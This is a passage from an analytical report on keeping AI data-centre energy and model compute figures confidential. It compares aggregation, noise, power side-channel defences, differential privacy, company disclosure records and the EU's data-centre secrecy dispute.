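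Countries with few operators are the most exposed, because the EU's minimum of three data centres does not apply to national totals. *EU Data Centre Sustainability Insights*, a website that charts the Commission's 2025 report, lists six countries without data: Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. If the EU total included sites in those countries, subtracting the other 21 national totals from it would give the six countries' combined use. If only one country were missing, the subtraction would give that country's exact total.

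### Delays and company-wide figures

EU reports are due in May of the following year, so electricity that a site uses in January may not be reported for 16 months. By then, a training run that began that month has probably ended. The delay also makes a developer's efficiency figures less useful to rivals, because at the rate of algorithmic improvement that Bucknall and colleagues cite, achieving the same performance 16 months later takes a quarter of the compute.

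Delaying publication does less to protect a parameter count, because the count doesn't change while the model is in service. A yearly total hides when in the year a site was busy, whereas monthly totals could reveal the start and end of a large training run even if published years later.

Companies can hide individual sites by reporting one total for the whole business. Maksimov notes that a company such as Amazon can combine the figures for its data centres with those for its warehouses and grocery stores. A 2024 review that Maksimov cites found that only Meta and Apple, out of 13 major operators of AI data centres, regularly reported data-centre electricity separately. Only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware.

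An average over several models also hides each model's figure, but readers may be able to work out the figures from two such averages. Suppose a company has a small and a large model, which handle 90 and 10 percent of prompts, and reports an average of 0.30 watt-hours per prompt. A year later, the split is 80 to 20 and the average is 0.45. If each model's energy per prompt has stayed the same, the small model must use 0.15 watt-hours per prompt and the large one 1.65. A reader would need to know the split in both years to calculate this, and companies rarely publish it.

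### Secure aggregation

If companies don't trust the agency that collects their figures, they can use secure aggregation to calculate a total without showing their own figures to anyone. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel out when the agency adds up the results.

In the example of the three sites, suppose the first and second owners agree on 50, the first and third on 20, and the second and third on 10:

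| Owner | Calculation | Number sent to the collector |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 + 50 + 20 | 74 |
| Second | 3 − 50 + 10 | −37 |
| Third | 0.2 − 20 − 10 | −29.8 |
| Total | | 7.2 |

Real systems choose the random numbers so that each company's message looks completely random to the collector. Secure aggregation hides the inputs from the collector, but it doesn't limit what anyone can learn from the total. The second owner can still subtract its 3 TWh from the published 7.2 and learn as much about the first site as before.

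Hiding the contributions from the collector can even make the total riskier to publish, because the collector can't apply the p-percent rule without additional cryptography. It also can't tell whether a company has entered kilowatt-hours instead of megawatt-hours. If a company drops out after the others have sent their figures, the random numbers no longer cancel unless the system has a way to recover them. The method wouldn't suit the EU's database, because the Commission needs each site's figures to produce that site's label.

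### What the missing detail costs

Hiding exact figures affects people differently, depending on what they need to know:

| Method | Grid planner | Resident near one site | Climate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | Can't tell where the demand is | Learns nothing about the site | Loses little if all sites report |
| Withheld total | Loses a whole region's figure | Loses nothing more | Has to estimate the gap |
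| Efficiency class | Learns nothing about demand | Learns how efficient the site is, but not how much it uses | Can compare cooling, but not calculate emissions |
| Size range | Gets only a minimum for the largest sites | Gets only a minimum for the largest sites | Makes large errors when adding up sites |
| Yearly delay | Gets the data too late for new connections | Learns of growth after it has happened | Loses little when studying long-term trends |
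| Company-wide figure | Can't tell where the demand is | Learns nothing about the site | Can't match electricity use to local grids |
| Secure aggregation | Has the same problem as with a total | Has the same problem as with a total | Can't rely on anyone to have checked the inputs |

Even an exact yearly figure wouldn't give grid planners enough detail. Maksimov explains that demand during a training run can jump or drop in under a second. In Virginia, voltage fluctuations once caused 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators, and grid operators had to cut power-plant output quickly to prevent wider outages. To prepare for such events, planners need technical models of each site and measurements of its load. Data centre operators could provide this information in confidence, so publishing only totals need not harm planning. But American operators mostly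 report their peak demand when they apply for a connection, and the national reliability standards don't require them to provide the rest.

Residents have no such confidential channel. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the EU's labels leave out each data centre's strain on the grid, water use and waste heat. An efficient site can still be a much bigger burden than an inefficient one. A site that uses 4 TWh a year with a PUE of 1.1 would get an A, but its cooling and other overhead alone would use 0.36 TWh, nearly twice the total consumption of a 0.2 TWh site rated G.

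Climate researchers can estimate a country's emissions from data centres by multiplying the centres' total electricity use by the grid's carbon intensity, so missing reports are a bigger problem for this estimate than aggregation. But they need figures for individual sites to study how climate or cooling equipment affects electricity use.

Removing the names from those figures might not protect the operators. After the Commission raised concerns about commercial confidentiality, Charis Papaevangelou asked it for anonymised data on each site, including energy use, PUE and water use. If the Commission released such data for a year that the labels also cover, a reader could calculate each anonymous site's efficiency classes and look for a matching label. In a small country, there might be only one match.

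Another option is to let researchers analyse the exact figures without publishing them. The EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026) describes how researchers can work with the agency's confidential data at its Washington headquarters. They must complete training, sign a non-disclosure agreement and affirm that they are US citizens, and their employer must sign a separate agreement. The EIA expects about 20 applicants a year. If the EIA offered the same access to data from the planned data-centre survey, researchers could study individual sites, but the agency would still have to check that their published results didn't reveal any one site's electricity use.

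## Adding noise to sensor readings and to published figures

Random noise does little to protect power sensor readings, because an attacker can average it away over many readings. It works better on a published total, since readers may get only one figure a year. But if one data centre accounts for much of the total, completely hiding its contribution takes so much noise that the total becomes useless.

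### How averaging removes noise

Suppose a server draws 300 watts when it runs one model and 301 watts when it runs another. Its sensor adds an independent random error to every reading, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 5 watts. Someone who takes one reading and guesses which model is running will be right about 54 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But the noise in an average shrinks as the number of readings grows:

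noise in the average = noise in one reading ÷ √(number of readings)

Averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to 0.5 watts, and the attacker's guess is then right 84 percent of the time. With 400 readings, it is right 98 percent of the time. Intel's energy counters give about 1,000 readings a second, so collecting 400 would take less than half a second. If the noise were doubled, the attacker would need four times as many readings for the same accuracy.

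To recover an architecture, an attacker has to line up traces from repeated runs and average them at each moment of the computation. A deployed model constantly repeats the same computation, so the attacker can record many runs. Heavy background load made the attack by Gao and colleagues much less accurate, but they warn that repeated measurements would reduce this noise too.

Making the sensor coarser can work better than adding noise. A sensor that rounds to the nearest 10 watts shows 300 for both models, however many readings the attacker takes, as long as the power draw is steady. If the draw fluctuates by about 5 watts, some readings round to 290 or 310. The 301-watt model produces slightly more readings of 310, so the average reveals the difference again. Adding noise before rounding can therefore make a coarse sensor reveal more.

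### Intel's filtered energy counters

Intel's SGX technology is meant to protect programs even from the machine's administrator, so restricting the energy counters to administrators isn't enough. Intel therefore added a filter that changes the counters' values whenever SGX is on. System software can also turn the filter on without SGX, and it then stays on until the machine restarts.

The first version of Intel's filter, in 2020, replaced the measured energy with an estimate based on the processor's activity. Over one-second intervals, the estimate could differ from the unfiltered value by up to 50 percent. In 2021 Intel switched to adding random noise and changing how the counters update. The typical error is now under 2 percent for one-second intervals and 5 to 15 percent for intervals of a tenth of a second. A 2024 update extended the filter to another counter and, on recent server processors,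 made the noise grow with the processor's power draw.

In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another. The filtered counter may report anything from 165 to 185 joules for either set. Intel claims only that the filter largely reduces the link between the data and the reading. If the filter simply added independent noise across that range, averaging 100 runs would reduce the noise to about 0.6 joules, which would reveal the two-joule difference.

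The filter doesn't slow programs down, and customers can still measure their energy use over a second or more. But an attacker can also measure over these longer intervals. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the average layer ran for about a second, so the filter might not hide much of a network's structure. The processor also still uses the unfiltered values to manage its power, so its clock frequency reveals changes in the true power draw.

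### Disguising the power draw itself

Changing the sensor's output does nothing against someone with a probe. To stop them, a chip's designer or operator has to change the power draw itself. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of defences, describes several ways to do this:

- Balanced logic switches the same number of bits in every operation, so the power draw no longer depends on the data.
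- Shuffling randomises the order in which the chip processes neurons or filters, which makes it harder to match traces from different runs.
- Noise injection uses extra circuits that draw power at random. It is simple but increases energy use.
- Analog filters smooth out brief changes in the power signal.

The first two mainly protect a network's weights. A wide layer still needs more operations than a narrow one, so it takes longer regardless of the order of the operations or how many bits each one switches.

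An operator could also run dummy work to keep the power draw constant, but this would be expensive. If a chip averages 400 watts, holding it at its 700-watt maximum would increase its electricity use by 75 percent. The dummy work would also inflate any energy total the company reported.

Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2019) found in *Maya* that steering a processor's power draw towards a constant target still leaks information. Their software reads the power draw every 20 milliseconds and adjusts it by changing the clock speed, forcing idle time or running dummy calculations. It can react only after the power draw has moved off target, so each new phase of a program causes a brief jump. These jumps look similar from run to run, so averaging over runs makes them clearer.

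Maya therefore makes power follow a changing target, formed by adding a wave to random noise and varying the properties of both. The resulting power trace looks like a program's activity but is unrelated to the real program. Every run produces a different trace, and averaging 1,000 traces of each program gave nearly identical results for all the programs tested.

The researchers trained classifiers to recognise which of eight ordinary programs was running, or which of three videos a program was encoding. They assumed that the attacker knew how Maya worked and could train on disguised traces:

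| Defence | Accuracy for programs | Accuracy for videos | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 percent | 99 percent | None |
| Constant target | 67 percent | 79 percent | 100 percent |
| Moving target | 20 percent | 39 percent | 50 percent |
| Guessing | 13 percent | 33 percent | |

Programs ran slower with the moving target but drew 29 percent less power on average, so each job used only slightly more energy than before. The slowdown is the main drawback, since a provider whose models ran 50 percent slower would need 50 percent more machines to serve the same customers. Pothukuchi and colleagues suggest switching Maya on only for sensitive tasks, but a provider that wants to hide a model's architecture would need it whenever the model runs.

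Maya's developers tested it on Intel processors and did not try to hide a neural network. Maya makes adjustments every 20 milliseconds, which might disguise the layers in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where each layer ran for one second. A GPU could run many layers between two adjustments. Maya's developers also excluded attackers who use fast equipment such as oscilloscopes.

### Differential privacy

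A statistics agency can limit how many noisy versions of a total anyone sees by adding noise once and publishing the result. If it drew new noise every time someone asked for the same total, people could average the answers to reduce the noise, just as they can with repeated sensor readings.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one contributor's data can change a published result. Take any two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one contributor. A method of publishing is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

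probability of a result in S with D ≤ e^ε × probability of a result in S with D′

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives more protection. At ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of 2.7. A reader who thought two possibilities equally likely can therefore become at most 73 percent sure of one of them. This limit holds even if the reader knows every other contributor's figure and subtracts them all from the published total.

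The simplest way to achieve this for a total is the Laplace mechanism. It draws random noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, in which larger errors become steadily less likely. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one contributor can change the total:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × sensitivity ÷ ε

Suppose a country's 20 data centres use 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and the largest uses 4. The agency has to set the sensitivity to 4 TWh to hide whether that site is in the total. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 TWh. The published total would have a 37 percent chance of being wrong by more than 4 TWh and a 4 percent chance of being negative.

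### Hiding a site's figure but not its existence

Business statistics are often hard to protect with noise because a few businesses are far larger than the rest. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Disneyland Resort in California, which has about 36,000 employees. Enough noise to hide whether the resort exists would make the region's employment figures meaningless, and everyone knows it exists anyway. Similarly, enough noise to hide whether a large data centre exists would make regional energy figures meaningless, and people already know the data centre is there.

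One proposal is to hide only a business's exact figure. The agency chooses a band around the true value and adds enough noise to make any two values within the band hard to tell apart. With a band of 10 percent either way, the largest site in the example could have used 3.6 or 4.4 TWh instead of 4. The sensitivity is then 0.4 TWh, and at ε = 1 the noise falls to 0.57 TWh, or about 6 percent of the total. The other 19 sites use about 0.3 TWh each, so the same noise hides each site's entire use, at an ε below 1.

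The largest site gets less protection. A reader who knows the other sites' electricity use can subtract it from the published total and estimate the largest site's use to within about 14 percent. Values further apart than the band are also easier to distinguish. For example, the published total could change a reader's odds between 4 and 5.6 TWh by a factor of up to 55. The noise keeps a rival from learning the exact figure, but the rival can still use the published total to improve a rough estimate from satellite images.

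A fixed percentage also protects small contributors poorly when they aren't hidden in a large total. Webb and colleagues point out that a 10 percent band around a shop's three employees runs from 2.7 to 3.3, which still reveals the exact number. They recommend a band whose width grows with the square root of the figure. If the band for the largest site ran from 3.6 to 4.4 TWh, the band for a site that uses 0.04 TWh would run from 0.01 to 0.09 TWh, compared with 0.036 to 0.044 TWh under a fixed percentage.

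Readers need to know how much noise the agency added to a total to judge its accuracy. But if the agency scales the noise to the largest site's electricity use, readers can calculate that site's use from the amount of noise. Webb and colleagues designed one of their two methods so that the agency can safely publish the amount of noise.

*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) proposes another approach, which gives larger businesses a larger ε, which means weaker privacy. Webb and colleagues object that policymakers may find it hard to justify giving some businesses strictly weaker guarantees than others. Withholding figures instead can leave most of the data unpublished. They report that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60 percent of the 3.6 million figures in its quarterly tables on employment and wages.

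### Capping the largest sites

An agency that wants to hide whole sites can reduce the noise by limiting how much any site can add to the total. With a cap of 1 TWh, the largest site counts as 1 TWh instead of 4, so the sensitivity is also 1. The total is then 3 TWh too low before the agency adds any noise. If none of the other 19 sites uses more than 0.5 TWh, different caps give these results at ε = 1:

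| Cap (TWh) | Total before noise (TWh) | Noise (TWh) | Typical overall error (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

No cap reduces the typical error much below a third of the true total. The agency can't correct the bias by publishing the amount it cut, because anyone could add that 3 TWh to the cap and get the largest site's electricity use.

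### Multiplicative noise

An older method in business statistics multiplies each contributor's figure by a random factor close to 1 before adding up the results. If each factor in the example is equally likely to take any value between 0.9 and 1.1, the total has noise of 0.24 TWh, less than half that of the Laplace mechanism with a 10 percent band.

Multiplicative noise is less accurate where one site dominates, because the errors can't cancel out. It also gives a weaker guarantee. A reader who works out that the largest site's altered figure is 4.2 TWh, and knows the range of the factors, can be certain the true figure is between 3.8 and 4.7 TWh. With Laplace noise, the reader can never rule out a value completely. Webb and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yang and colleagues, which found that multiplicative noise protects small figures too little and significantly distorts large totals.

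The agency also has to decide whether to keep each site's factor the same from year to year. If it does, readers can calculate exact growth rates. With a factor of 0.95, a site that grows from 4 to 5 TWh appears to grow from 3.8 to 4.75 TWh, and both increases are 25 percent. If the agency draws a new factor each year, readers can estimate the energy use of a site with steady consumption by averaging several years of published figures.

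### How repeated releases use up the privacy budget

In differential privacy, the ε values of separate releases add up. Five yearly totals at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 5 for a site that appears in all of them, which raises the limit on the change in odds from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 148. With noise of 0.57 TWh in each total, a reader who knew the other sites' figures could average the five totals and estimate the consumption of a site that used a steady 4 TWh a year to within about 6 percent. To keep the combined ε at 1, the agency would have to make the noise in each total five times as large, or 2.8 TWh.

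Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, does better over many releases because the privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of their number. More frequent publication still uses up the privacy budget quickly. *Your bids are showing* (Ravi, 2026), a study of confidentiality in electricity markets, reports that a daily release at ε = 4 adds up to an ε of 164 over a year.

An agency that publishes electricity, water and computing energy totals covering the same site must also divide the privacy budget among them, which means adding more noise to each. A privacy guarantee set for one site protects an owner of several sites less well. Ravi calculates that an ε of 10 for one generating unit becomes 22.7 for a power plant with two units and 56.2 for one with four. An agency may therefore have to treat all of a cloud company's sites as one contributor to protect the company.

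### A test on electricity data

Ravi tested differential privacy on data from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Sixty days after each trading day, ERCOT publishes how much electricity every power plant offered to sell at each price. Other grid operators hide their plants' names, but this gives limited protection. After removing the names from ERCOT's data, Ravi used public records to match 25 percent of the generating units that could be checked in 2025 to the right plant.

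The proposed alternative is to publish monthly totals for each type of plant and price range, with Gaussian noise added. Ravi caps each unit's contribution at 600 megawatts and protects all the offers it makes in a calendar year. At ε = 10, the noise in each total is about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with the 23 gigawatts that one group of gas plants offers in an average month.

The market-wide curve of supply at different prices stayed within 11 percent of the true curve. Ravi also measured how well an attacker who knew every other unit's offers could estimate the share of capacity that the remaining unit offered at high prices. The estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the true shares when the totals were exact and 0.23 when they were noisy. Readers cannot use monthly totals, noisy or exact, to answer questions about a single hour or a single plant.

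Some of the noisy totals were negative, which is impossible for real offers. Replacing them with zero pushes the results upwards, because it removes the negative errors and leaves the positive ones. At ε = 4, this produced a 40 percent error in the supply curve. Ravi instead recommends publishing the negative values and using all the noisy totals to fit a supply curve that never falls as the price rises. This reduced the error to 25 percent.

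The theory doesn't determine which ε is safe. Ravi chose values by comparing what attackers could still learn with how useful the data remained. The 2020 US Census released its redistricting data at an ε of 17.14 for each person.

Researchers have also tried differential privacy on other electricity data. *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* (2026) applies it to voltage measurements from local grids. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) applies it to household electricity use under California's privacy rules, and warns that the noise has to be much larger if customers add it themselves instead of trusting the power company to do so. Likewise, if all 20 data centre operators in the example each added noise of 0.57 TWh to their own figures, the total would have noise of about 2.5 TWh.

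No published study appears to have tested these methods on data centres' electricity use or AI developers' training compute. Data centres would probably be harder to protect than power plants because a single data centre can account for a large share of a small country's total. In Ravi's study, by contrast, a 600-megawatt unit makes up less than 3 percent of the 23 gigawatts that the gas group offers.

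A figure for a single AI model isn't combined with figures for other models, so only the noise conceals it. If a developer added enough noise to leave the model's training compute uncertain by a factor of two, readers would learn little more than they would from a range. A regulator couldn't use the figure to check whether a model near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP had crossed it. And if the developer added new noise each time it reported the same figure, readers could average the reports to estimate the true value.

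### How the methods compare

The table applies each method to the largest site in the example and assumes the reader already knows that the site uses between 1 and 10 TWh a year. The exact figures are accurate to the nearest gigawatt-hour (0.001 TWh). For the noisy totals, the leakage is based on the range that contains the true value 90 percent of the time, assuming the noise happens to be close to zero.

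| Method | Leakage to the public | Leakage to someone who knows the other 19 sites' use | Accuracy | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure for the site | 13.2 bits | 13.2 bits | Site's use to the nearest gigawatt-hour | With the site's capacity, shows how busy it is |
| Two significant figures | 6.5 bits | 6.5 bits | Site's use within about 1 percent | Still precise enough to compare developers' efficiency |
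| One significant figure | 3.2 bits | 3.2 bits | Site's use within about 13 percent | Precision depends on the first digit |
| Range of 2 to 5 TWh | 1.3 bits | 1.3 bits | Site's use within a factor of 1.6 | A second range with different limits can narrow it |
| Exact total for 20 sites | None | 13.2 bits | Total to the nearest gigawatt-hour | Subtracting the known sites reveals the largest |
| Total with noise that hides each figure to within 10 percent | None | 2.3 bits | Total within about 6 percent | Averaging several years removes much of the noise |
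| Total with noise that hides whole sites | None | Almost none | Total wrong by 57 percent on average scale | Too inaccurate to use |

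## The dispute over how much should stay secret

AI developers have good reason to withhold parameter counts, and to avoid publishing training compute together with the amount of training data. They have less reason to withhold energy per prompt or the name of their cloud company, which reveal almost nothing about a model. The EU's confidentiality rule for data centres does little to protect AI models, because most of the figures it covers describe buildings.

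### The reasons companies give

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could publish. In 2025 some companies explained why they withheld an answer, and Google gave the most detail. It wrote that exact FLOP and parameter counts "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the architecture and training data. It added that bad actors could combine such numbers to work out more. Google believed that the risk to trade secrets and the risk of security weaknesses through reverse engineering outweighed the benefit of publishing.

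Google gave different reasons for other indicators, saying that details about training data could help attackers poison that data, that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impacts, and that total development costs are highly confidential. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators, saying the information was proprietary and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators.

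Anthropic's reason is hard to test because the company doesn't say what a competitor would learn. Google's claim about combined figures is easier to check. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Dividing the compute by six times the tokens gives about 83 billion parameters, if training went through the corpus once. The same calculation gives almost the exact size of Llama 3.1 405B, so two published totals can reveal how large a model is.

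But this argument applies only to publishing training compute together with token and parameter counts. The compute total alone gives a reader roughly one bit of information about the model's size. Google could therefore publish its training compute and keep the other two figures secret, although rivals would still learn how much they had to invest to keep up.

Google has about as much reason to hide development costs as to hide compute, because a reader can estimate one from the other. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million, and a rival who knew that cost could estimate the hours.

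The lack of a standard method is a weaker reason for keeping figures secret. It makes companies' figures hard to compare, but a company can describe its own method, as the EU's form requires. Google described its method when it published its energy figure for the median Gemini prompt.

### What companies disclosed about compute and energy

Nine of the 100 indicators in 2025 concerned compute, including the energy, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run. The 13 companies satisfied 26 percent of them on average:

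| Companies | Compute indicators satisfied, out of nine |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute and energy used for their final training runs. Nine companies named their compute provider, the only compute indicator that most companies satisfied. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least about it.

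Writer is a counterexample because its model is closed, yet it disclosed how much computation the model needs for a specified task. Readers can calculate active parameters from such a figure. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies that sell mainly to businesses have more to gain from openness, since their customers take on some of the model's risks and want assurances about it. Writer and IBM may also have less to lose than Google. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million for its model.

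AI21 disclosed much less in 2025 than in 2024. Its 2024 answers, about its Jurassic-2 model, included the exact number of chips (768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPU v4s). In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors" for its newer model, Jamba 1.6, roughly 60 percent from Nvidia and 40 percent from Google. It no longer gave the compute, energy, emissions or amount of data. On environmental impact, it wrote that its compute providers have sustainability and carbon offset programmes.

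That answer doesn't mention competitors or reverse engineering. AI21 had also published Jamba's weights, so anyone could already count its parameters, though a compute total could have helped a rival estimate how much data AI21 used.

Other companies also became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but declined to name one in 2025, although a provider's name reveals nothing about a model's design. In 2024 Meta disclosed how many chips it used (16,000 A100s), but in 2025 it disclosed only the chip type and the total chip-hours. Wan and colleagues count this as a loss of information. However, chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute than a chip count without the length of the run.

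Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted did so in 2025. One company declined because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for businesses that serve other businesses, yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21, all serve mainly businesses.

Companies may have reasons besides trade secrets to withhold information about compute. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that they are reluctant to disclose it partly because it relates to environmental impact, which could expose them to legal liability. But the index also found that compute disclosure had improved that year, so the decline in 2025 reversed a recent trend.

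### What missing figures cost everyone else

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10 percent in 2022. By early 2025, most new models came with too little information for outsiders to estimate either. Of the tokens processed by the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter in May 2025, 84 percent went through models with neither direct figures nor enough information for an estimate. Only one of the 20, a Llama model, had direct figures.

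Without disclosed figures, people relied on weak estimates. The widely quoted claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours began with a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Multiplying 0.3 watt-hours, the figure Google published in 2009 for a search, by ten gave the estimate. Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI, and search technology had changed greatly since 2009.

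Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Of these, 53 repeated the estimate of 3 watt-hours per query or the comparison with a search, and only five called for caution or more transparency. Altman's later figure of 0.34 watt-hours is about a ninth of that estimate, though it is for newer models. Secrecy can therefore hurt companies too, by leaving the public to believe an estimate that is far too high.

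Luccioni and colleagues answer the argument about competition by pointing out that food companies publish ingredients and healthcare companies publish side effects, and both industries remain competitive. But the comparison with food supports only limited disclosure. An ingredients list usually ranks ingredients by weight without giving the full recipe, so it is more like publishing a range for a model's parameter count than the exact number.

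Luccioni and colleagues also want policymakers to consider mandatory reports broken down by model, pattern of use and physical infrastructure. Such reports would let customers choose efficient models but could reveal the models' relative sizes.

### Whether hiding a design makes it safer

Computer scientists have long argued over security claims like Google's warning about bad actors. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the debate to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Keeping a design secret doesn't remove its flaws, but it makes outside researchers less likely to find and report them, and the designers may feel safer than they are.

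Hall and colleagues object to secrecy as the main defence, but they concede that it can help a little. A well-defended system may be harder to attack if the attacker must first find out how it works.

A cipher's users keep only the key secret, and the closest equivalent in an AI model is its weights. A developer that protects its weights properly should be able to publish the parameter count and training compute without making the weights easier to steal. Hiding the architecture would make attacks like Horvath and colleagues' harder, since they assumed that an attacker already knew it when they extracted weights from Nvidia's small GPU modules. But compute and energy totals wouldn't reveal the number and width of the layers, which the attacker needs.

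The security argument does not address Google's concern about competitors, because a rival that learns a more efficient design can use it without seeing the weights. Hall and colleagues reply that security companies also claimed openness would harm innovation, and that growing transparency does not appear to have crippled their industry. But an industry can do well while an individual company loses its lead. A law that requires every developer to publish the same figures would reduce this disadvantage, because each company would also learn about its rivals. However, the company with the most efficient methods would still have the most to lose.

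Security researchers often report a flaw to a company privately and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. AI developers could similarly give a model's size to a regulator at release and publish it when they retire the model. Outsiders could then check old estimates of its size, and rivals would learn less about current products.

### How the EU made data-centre figures confidential

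European lawmakers finished revising the Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) observes that lawmakers probably did not expect much controversy over the directive's reporting duties for data centres. The Commission wrote the detailed rules in 2024, and Article 5 of those rules keeps each data centre's figures confidential.

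In April 2026 the journalists' group Investigate Europe and its partners revealed that this clause was almost identical to one proposed by Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies said that confidentiality protects commercial interests, and the similar wording doesn't establish whether those interests were real.

In May, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission demanding that it delete the clause, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). They cited ten legal experts who had told Investigate Europe that the clause probably breached the Aarhus Convention and EU laws on access to information. They also cited an internal email in which a senior Commission official told national authorities that they were "obliged to keep confidential"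 all information on individual data centres. The Commission was revising the rules and indicated that it would keep the clause largely intact.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, tested the clause with freedom-of-information requests in all 27 member states. Its reporters asked for every indicator that operators submit, including electricity, water, waste heat and refrigerant types. They also asked the Commission for a sample of its full dataset. In the Netherlands, some large data centres had public electricity figures and 47 had public water figures. Elsewhere, Hale reports, authorities said that they didn't hold the data or that it was confidential.

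In late September 2026, shortly after the Commission presented its efficiency labels, Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint with the Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee. Lighthouse Reports argues that the Commission has breached all three rights the convention guarantees: access to environmental information, participation in decisions and access to justice. The committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible, according to Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*.

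Even if the committee rules against the EU, it can't strike down Article 5, because it is a facilitative body and not a court, as Day explains in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. In November 2025 the British government refused to endorse two of the committee's findings against the United Kingdom. The convention's members won't hold their next regular meeting until about 2029, so they could take years to formally endorse a finding against the EU. A finding could still strengthen the case of anyone who challenged a refusal to release information in court.

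### The legal tests

Companies that want to keep a figure secret often call it a trade secret. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A closed model's parameter count would probably meet all three conditions. Developers guard it, rivals could use it, and public estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more. An open model's parameter count does not meet the first condition. A data centre's power capacity is doubtful as a secret where permits state it or satellite images show the cooling equipment. A site's yearly electricity use is more likely to qualify, because it shows how busy the machines are.

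The directive protects companies against people who obtain or use a secret unlawfully, but it leaves governments free to require disclosure in the public interest, even when the information meets the conditions for protection.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty to which the EU is a party, gives the public a right to environmental information, which it defines broadly enough to include energy that affects the environment. An authority may refuse a request on grounds of commercial confidentiality, but only where the law protects that confidentiality to safeguard a legitimate economic interest. The authority must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Commercial confidentiality doesn't justify withholding information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

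Exhaust from a data centre's diesel generators is clearly an emission. Electricity use is less clearly one, because most of the resulting emissions come from power stations elsewhere. An authority might therefore have to weigh disclosure of a site's electricity use against the operator's commercial interest. Critics object that Article 5 declares all the figures confidential in advance, which prevents authorities from considering each site or figure individually.

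With a uniform confidentiality rule, officials don't have to assess thousands of separate claims, and operators may report more willingly if they know that nobody will publish their figures. But many larger operators still appear not to have reported under the rule.

### Which figures would reveal a model

Whether secrecy protects a model depends on the figure:

| Withheld figure | What it reveals about a model | What else it reveals |
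|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Its size | Roughly what it costs to serve |
| Training compute alone | About one bit about its size | How much a rival would have to invest |
| Training compute and token count | Its size, almost exactly | The developer's balance of size and data |
| Training compute and energy | Little more than compute alone | The developer's efficiency |
| Energy per prompt | Very little | The efficiency of the service |
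| Name of the compute provider | Nothing | A business relationship |
| A site's yearly electricity | At most, a limit on training compute | How busy the site is |
| A site's refrigerants and waste heat | Nothing | How it cools its machines |

Even if a developer spent a year training one model at a site, the site's electricity use would give only a rough idea of the model's size. Suppose a site with a PUE of 1.2 used 280 gigawatt-hours that year, and all its computing ran on H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per chip, the training run would have taken about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer used between 20 and 2,000 training tokens per parameter, the model could have had from 140 billion to 1.4 trillion parameters.

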